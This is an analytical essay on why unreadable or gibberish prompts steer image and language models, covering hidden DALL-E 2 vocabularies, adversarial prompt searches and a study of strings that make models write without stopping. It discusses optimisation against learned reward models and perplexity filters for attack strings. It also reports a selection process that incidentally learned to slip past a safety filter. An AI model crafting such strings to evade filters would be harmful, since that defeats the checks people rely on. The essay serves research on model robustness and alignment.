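With eight tokens, PEZ nearly matches a readable prompt about ten times as long on the first two sets and beats it on portraits. Shortening the readable prompt to eight tokens lowers its scores a lot, but nobody optimised those eight tokens, so this isn't a fair test of readable language. The scoring model is also related to the one that guided the search, so it may share some of its odd associations.

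Soft prompts scored well below PEZ's strings on all four sets, although they usually beat token strings on text tasks. Stable Diffusion learned to draw from the vectors that CLIP produces for real text, and a soft prompt can match an image while being unlike those vectors. Long token prompts had a milder version of this problem. Adding tokens kept improving the match with CLIP's image vector, but the generated pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

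PEZ's strings do better on the tests for stable meaning than the words from DALL-E 2. Different seeds gave varied pictures with the same content, and the illustration style carried over to pictures of a tiger and of the streets of Paris. Joining the prompts for two unrelated images combined their contents. But the real words in these strings could account for much of this success, and Wen and colleagues say they supply a significant amount of the information. Testing the gibberish without the real words would be more direct.

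### Invented words after DALL-E 2

Later research is better controlled than the original examples. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) studied people's well-known tendency to match the invented word "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a round one. They invented 648 words, half from letters that people associate with sharpness (such as k, t and i) and half from letters associated with roundness (such as b, m and o). Each word has three syllables, with the first repeated at the end, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo".

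To score the words, they took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and ten such as "plump", and used CLIP's vectors to find the direction that separates the two groups:

$$u = \sum_{a \in \text{sharp}} \hat{v}_a - \sum_{a \in \text{round}} \hat{v}_a, \qquad \gamma(w) = \hat{v}_w \cdot \hat{u}.$$

Here *v<sub>w</sub>* is the vector for an invented word, or for a picture generated from it, and the hats indicate vectors of length one. A high score means that the word is closer to the sharp adjectives. Alper and Averbuch-Elor report strong evidence of the human pattern in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They chose the words by rule, so the selection of lucky strings can't explain this result. The result also means that model outputs can match people's judgments about words that neither the models nor the people have learned.

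A similar effect may explain "Crungus", a nonsense word that in 2022 produced a distinctive creature across seeds and on several image generators. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes that "cr" recalls "crush" and "crumble", "ung" recalls "fungus" and "dungeon", and "us" recalls Latin species names. If so, other words built from such sound clusters should produce more coherent images than random strings of the same length.

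People also interpret invented words through similar-sounding real ones. Matsuhira and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with one trained to do this, so that "broin" falls between "brain" and "bone". They tested 242 invented words that lay roughly midway between two real ones. For 55% to 71% of the words, depending on the settings, at least two of ten images showed both of the nearest concepts. The higher figures may be inflated, because the researchers' detector makes more mistakes on abstract images. The experiment shows that developers can build this human habit into a generator, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary CLIP encoder does the same.

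Much of this evidence comes from generators that use CLIP, and many newer ones don't rely on it. According to *Follow the Flow* (2025), the FLUX models mainly use the language model T5-XXL, and SANA uses the language model Gemma. That paper's tests left out rare words and misspellings, so they don't show how these encoders handle gibberish. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) reports that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev still draw garbled text, so the method of copying words from pictures would still be possible.

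One report that the method works on DALL-E 3 comes from *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short post by the database company Weaviate. It describes feeding back "cagama gur gerano" and getting a fantasy creature. This is weak evidence, since almost any unfamiliar name could pass for a fantasy creature's, so it is unclear whether the effect persists with newer encoders. Like older encoders, they cut unfamiliar words into pieces, so some associations probably survive. But the pieces differ, so a particular word may stop working.

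### A private vocabulary?

The evidence does not support the idea that text-to-image models have a private vocabulary. Of the original phrases, only "Apoploe vesrreaitais" usually produces the expected images, which are of birds, and it sometimes produces insects instead. Resemblance to real words is a better explanation, because Gontijo Lopes and Millière used it to construct new words that produced the intended images. This explanation hasn't been proved for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" itself. A simple test would be to replace "apo" and "plo" with pieces of fish names and leave the rest unchanged.

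A person could share some of these associations. Millière writes that his words are "not completely inscrutable to humans" who know the languages, and someone who speaks French and Italian has a fair chance of finding the birds in "uccoisegeljaros". The original phrase is harder, because a reader with some Latin might guess that it names a species, but "apo" and "plo" are too short and common to suggest swifts and weavers unless the reader already knows that the answer is birds. One could compare people with the model by asking zoologists to match a set of such phrases to a list of animal groups, then checking their choices against the model's pictures. The zoologists would probably do better than chance but worse than the model, which was trained on far more captions with Latin names than they have read and must produce an image even when the resemblance is faint.

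## Do these strings show that learned concepts diverge from human meaning?

Text-to-image models seem to have no private vocabulary, but they respond to resemblances too faint for most readers to notice. Language models give sensible answers to strings that most readers would find unreadable. These results might suggest that what a model has learned about a word like "star" or "good" differs from what people mean by it. Here, "learned concept" means whatever pattern in the input drives a model's response. One argument for divergence concerns how models read ordinary prompts today, and another concerns what would happen if a powerful system optimised for a learned concept.

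### The argument from equivalence

1. Some unreadable strings do the work of natural prompts.
2. A model that relied on the meaning people read in a prompt would not respond to those strings in that way.
3. So the model relies on other cues.

The conclusion could mean that the model relies on other cues only when given gibberish, or that it also does so when given ordinary prompts. People write their instructions in ordinary language, so only the second claim would matter to them.

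The first premise is only roughly true. Evil twins produce nearly the same range of answers as the original request, and most effective strings still contain words from it. Duan and colleagues describe their search as adding disorder to a text while trying to keep its meaning, which would make the strings badly damaged English, and they concede that the results inevitably include some of the original tokens.

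A defender of the argument can reply that recognisable words don't fully explain the strings' effects. Duan and colleagues' strings work clearly better than shuffled versions of the same words, and some of the indispensable tokens in Pythia's strings have no obvious connection to the output. This reply supports only a weaker premise, that some mostly unreadable strings have much of the effect of natural prompts, partly through tokens whose contribution people can't see.

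The second premise has a bigger problem, because someone who relies entirely on meaning can also respond to garbled text. Imagine a perfect reader of English who has to answer every message. For a string *s* and a possible request *r*, the reader's odds are

$$\frac{P(r \mid s)}{P(\text{not } r \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s \mid \text{not } r)} \cdot \frac{P(r)}{P(\text{not } r)}.$$

Suppose that one message in 100,000 is a question about how stars form, and that the fragments in the string are 300,000 times as likely in a garbled version of that question as in any other message. The odds that the string is a garbled version of the question are then about 3 to 1, so a person who had to guess should answer the question about stars. A model that does the same may be relying on the same meaning that person would.

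Duan and colleagues offer some evidence that models reconstruct the meaning. They converted a model's middle-layer activations into tokens while it read jumbled keywords from a problem about Brandon, who sells geckos. The keywords ended in "sold Brandon He", while the decoded text included "He sold" and "sold twice", which are in English order. But the decoded text repeats "sold" so often that some pairs would be in English order by chance, and the paper shows only a couple of examples.

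Even if models rely on strange cues to process gibberish, they might not use those cues on ordinary text. Training determines how a model responds to text like its training data but does little to constrain its response to other text. Two models that respond identically to every sentence people write could therefore still respond differently to every gibberish string.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues ran their deletion and replacement tests on Wikipedia passages as well as gibberish and got similar results. They suggest that language models may rely on a simplified model of language, in which not every token has a specific role in the grammar or meaning of the sentence. They compare this to image classifiers that rely on superficial correlations. If they are right, gibberish prompts work because of how models process all text, including ordinary prose.

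However, the evidence for this reply comes from the Wikipedia passages, so the argument no longer depends much on the gibberish. The passages also don't show that the model ignores meaning, since people skim too and could probably finish many of the shortened passages. A better test would delete words such as "not" and "unless", which change what a sentence means, and count how often the model's continuation stays the same when it should change. If it stayed the same about as often as after deleting "the", the model would be missing something that people rely on.

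The closest existing evidence comes from readable prompts. In Webson and Pavlick's experiment, one model scored as well when the template contained a question about whether a sentence was grammatical as when it contained a sensible question about inference. This result supports the argument's conclusion better than any gibberish string does, although the model dates from 2021.

### Features, artefacts or noise

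It is unclear whether language models are responding to something real in gibberish prompts. Researchers have argued for years about a similar question, whether image classifiers are responding to something real in adversarial examples. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* defines these as inputs with small, intentional changes that cause a model to make a false prediction. Gibberish prompts fit this definition loosely at best, since they differ greatly from ordinary sentences and the model's answer may be correct.

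Overfitting is one possible explanation for these strings, but *Ironing Out the Squiggles* says it is in tension with other evidence. The paper compares an overfitted model to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs in areas the tests didn't cover. Transfer between models is one difficulty, because a bug peculiar to one model shouldn't also appear in models that other people trained separately.

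Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers respond to real patterns that people overlook. Take a classifier that separates cats (*y* = 1) from dogs (*y* = −1), and let *f*(*x*) be a number it computes from an image *x*. This feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and it is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change δ that someone could make to the image:

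$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average value of 0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, and that an invisible change can shift it by 0.2 in either direction. A classifier gains accuracy by using the texture, but anyone who can alter the picture can reverse what it indicates.

To test this, they altered photographs imperceptibly until a classifier put each one in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information that helps classify ordinary photographs.

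The online journal *Distill* published several replies later in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that didn't fool other models and weren't useful for training a new classifier, so some adversarial examples seem to be just bugs. Gabriel Goh found that patterns people can see could explain part of the result in one version of the experiment. Eric Wallace, who also worked on universal triggers, showed that a model can learn from another model's ordinary mistakes, which suggests that the new classifier was partly copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are just bugs and others are not.

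Duan and colleagues adapted that paper's title for their own claim about text. Their similar experiment with gibberish training instructions lacks the crucial step, because the readable words in the instructions pointed to the right answer, whereas everything a person could see in the photographs pointed to the wrong class. A closer equivalent would use strings whose readable words are about cooking but which make a model write about astronomy. Researchers could pair these strings with answers about astronomy, train a new model on the pairs, and test it on ordinary astronomy questions. If the new model did better than one trained on the same answers with random strings, that would be good evidence that the strings contain real features that people overlook.

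Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, describes artefacts as a possibility between real features and bugs. An artefact results from the way an instrument processes a real signal. For example, someone who understands cameras can use lens flare to work out where the sun was, even though the flare is not an object in the scene. Similarly, a model may respond to patterns that exist only because of how it processes its input, and these could still be informative.

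The word pieces in DALL-E 2's gibberish could be artefacts of this kind, since any link between "apo" and birds depends on how a tokenizer splits Latin names. Other oddities, such as the padding in fixed-length strings, are probably artefacts of the search and therefore weak evidence about the model.

The remaining interpretation is that the surviving keywords steer the model and the other tokens are noise unlike the model's training data. A model has to produce some output for every input, and its response to the noise is arbitrary. This would be harmless as long as nobody enters such strings, or nothing bad happens when someone does.

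### How people respond to odd inputs

If people could predict how a model will respond to an odd input, the model's concept would be closer to the human one than it seems. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, tested this with pictures that look like abstract patterns or television static but that networks confidently label as objects. Participants saw each picture with two labels and guessed which one the machine had chosen. They guessed correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

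Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran further experiments in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020). They found that agreement between people and the networks was much weaker and more variable than it had first appeared. Agreement depended on which pictures and alternative labels the researchers chose, and for some ways of making the pictures there was none. People evidently share some of the networks' associations, but the 74% doesn't measure how many.

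Researchers could easily run the same experiment on text. Most people shown the star string would probably choose "describe the star formation process" over a question about soil. They would find it much harder to choose between that request and "list the brightest stars". By varying how similar the two options are, researchers could measure how much of a request people can recover from a string and compare that with how much a model recovers when given the same options.

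In *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them. Metamers are different stimuli that produce the same response. For example, two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look identical, because the eye reduces each to the responses of three kinds of cone. Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until a network's internal response matched its response to a natural picture or sound. When they matched the network's late stages, people usually couldn't recognise the result.

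Other networks often couldn't recognise one network's metamers either, so much of the divergence was peculiar to each network rather than a way of seeing that networks share and people lack. Evil twins are roughly metamers for a model's output, but many also work on other models. This suggests that they rely on something the models have in common, possibly keywords.

Metamers also show that two very different inputs can have the same effect without anything being wrong. Any system that discards information will treat some different inputs alike, as human colour vision constantly does. A model's concept diverges from human meaning in a way that matters when the model discards a distinction people care about, or responds to one they would consider irrelevant.

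### Unreadable strings that keep a model writing

Some noise is harmful. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often unreadable strings make a model keep writing far beyond any useful answer. They drew a random vector of 200 numbers and converted it into 40 points around the average token embedding of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They then replaced each point with the nearest token and sent the text to larger models. The strings mix several scripts and contain no clear request, so they are not unnatural prompts in the sense of prompts that work for a task.

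A response of 20,000 tokens or more counted as a runaway. Since this can be very rare, Eshra and colleagues estimated its probability in stages. They tested 1,000 strings, kept the 100 with the longest responses, and made small changes to their vectors to get 900 more that also passed the new cut-off. Then they repeated the process with a higher cut-off. After *k* rounds of selection, the estimate is

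$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{k} \cdot \frac{n}{1000},$$

where *n* is the number of runaways in the last set of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed three rounds. Its estimate of 0.000335 implies that 335 of the last 1,000 strings caused runaways. When runaways were common, 200 strings were enough and no selection was necessary.

| Model | Share of strings that caused a runaway |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
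| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.03% |

(The paper's text names Qwen3-14B as the lowest of the ten open models, but its results for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning are lower.)

Eshra and colleagues point out that these figures don't estimate how often runaways occur in normal use. The figures also depend heavily on the kind of gibberish. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 ran away on 0.93% of the strings made from Qwen's embeddings and 54.5% of those made from its own. When the researchers made strings from its embeddings by a cruder method that ignored how the embeddings are arranged, its median response was only 592 tokens. The estimates for the rarest events are less certain because the researchers checked the method against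 direct sampling in only four cases.

The responses show that the models usually recognised the strings as unreadable. DeepSeek's model wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then continued for about 18,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification, called it final, and kept revising it until reaching the token limit. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the user got no text.

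In a further test of DeepSeek's model, 11.5% of the strings kept it writing for 100,000 tokens. Somebody has to pay for that computation, which is a problem for the claim that odd inputs are harmless. But the study doesn't support the view that models find hidden meaning in gibberish. In many of the published examples, the model reached the same verdict about the string as a person would, but then failed to stop writing.

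### The argument from optimisation

The next argument is a reconstruction of a common worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

1. Optimising an input against a learned concept tends to find points where the concept and human meaning part.
2. A system that optimised hard against such a concept would reach those points.
3. Developers can give a system only a learned stand-in for human values, such as a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.
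4. So the system could bring about outcomes that score very well on the stand-in but that people would consider worthless or terrible.

Prompt searches provide small examples of the first premise. Wen and colleagues' longer image prompts kept scoring better on CLIP after the pictures had begun to get worse. The search for a question about Sebastian Vettel started with a readable question and ended with gibberish.

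The Vettel search arguably optimised the wrong thing, because it maximised the probability of a name rather than how well the string matched the model's concept of a sensible question about Vettel. When asked to judge, a language model overwhelmingly preferred the readable questions from Nando Tezoh and colleagues to the gibberish, as a person would. A model can therefore respond strongly to a string and still recognise that it is nonsense. A search could instead look for strings that the judge prefers, and this might also produce gibberish because judges are learned models too. Wallace and colleagues needed only three added words to make a sentiment classifier misjudge most of the positive reviews it saw.

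A more practical objection is that the search can stay among plausible inputs. Nando Tezoh and colleagues got much more readable questions by including a prior, and most of the points where concept and meaning part may lie among inputs that such a prior excludes. But this protection weakens as the search gets longer. Suppose that one plausible option in a million has a flaw that gives it a far higher score than it deserves. A system that compares *n* options and picks the highest score will choose a flawed one with probability

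$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{n}.$$

This is 0.01% for 100 options, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. The restriction limited the system to plausible options, as intended, but the system still chose badly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a comparable pattern with fluent text. They optimised a language model's answers against a learned model of preferences, then scored the answers with a larger preference model that stood in for people. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising. Penalising change from the starting model worked much like stopping early, and didn't give better answers for the same amount of change.

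A tight restriction also rules out good but unusual options. A system restricted to plans much like those people already make would be safer, but less useful for finding a new drug.

### Who enforces the restriction?

In the experiments on prompts, researchers write the restriction into the search, and the algorithm cannot drop it. The worry about powerful systems is that nobody could write it into the system's search. If a system's own objective doesn't include the restriction, someone has to impose it from outside, and the system's search may then favour whatever gets around it.

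The runaway study contains a mild example. A safety filter blocked 73% of the original strings before Claude could answer them. By the fourth stage of selection, it blocked only about 30%. Eshra and colleagues selected for long responses, and a blocked string doesn't produce one, so the selection also favoured strings that passed the filter, even though no part of the procedure targeted it.

The simplest way to screen out gibberish is to reject prompts with high perplexity. This should catch many prompts found by an algorithm, which usually have far higher perplexity than prompts written by people. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that machine-made attack strings had very high perplexity, but that a perplexity cut-off alone also rejected too many ordinary prompts. A classifier that used both length and perplexity did much better.

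False alarms matter because gibberish is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is gibberish, a filter that catches 99% of gibberish and wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary prompts will reject 99 gibberish prompts and 9,999 ordinary ones out of a million. About 99% of the rejected prompts are then ordinary, and many of them probably contain code, part numbers or a language the filter's model handles poorly.

A perplexity filter can also miss gibberish if it averages over the whole message. If a 500-token message contains 490 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 and ten tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 32,000, the overall perplexity is only about 23. A filter therefore has to examine short stretches separately, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

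A perplexity filter also checks only whether text is probable, so a search that it keeps near ordinary language can still stray from what people mean. The irrelevant stories that Batorski and colleagues used to steer models are fluent English and would probably pass, as would a fluent answer that exploits a flaw in a learned preference model.

The restriction might instead come from the system itself, if it had learned human values well enough to avoid options that people would reject. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that the AI safety researcher Davidad has come to think something like this. On this view, models are learning a "natural abstraction of the Good", a concept that systems converge on because it reflects something real, and they would become better still by improving themselves. Vendrov finds the change of mind strange. Gibberish prompts can't settle the disagreement. They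 show that learned quantities can have odd extremes, but the quantities tested, such as a model's probability for a name or a sentiment label, are far simpler than a concept of what is good, which could be more or less fragile than they are.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings imply different results on four tests. The best existing evidence on keywords favours the noise reading, because Duan and colleagues' strings worked far worse when the search couldn't use the original words. However, Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to their search method, and a better search might find strings that work without those words.

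| Test | Real features people overlook | Informative artefacts | Keywords plus noise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to other models | works even between unrelated models | works best between models that process text similarly | works only as far as the keywords do | partial, including between unrelated models |
| Removing keywords | much of the effect remains | some remains if the telling word pieces do | almost nothing remains | strings become far less effective |
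| Requiring fluency | some useful prompts disappear | most of the odd word pieces disappear, along with their effect | little is lost, since fluent text can contain the keywords | mixed, depending on the task and how strict the limit is |
| Larger models | the effect persists, because the features help prediction | the effect changes with the tokenizer and design | the noise matters less and the keywords work better | harder to match exactly, often better at reading damaged text |
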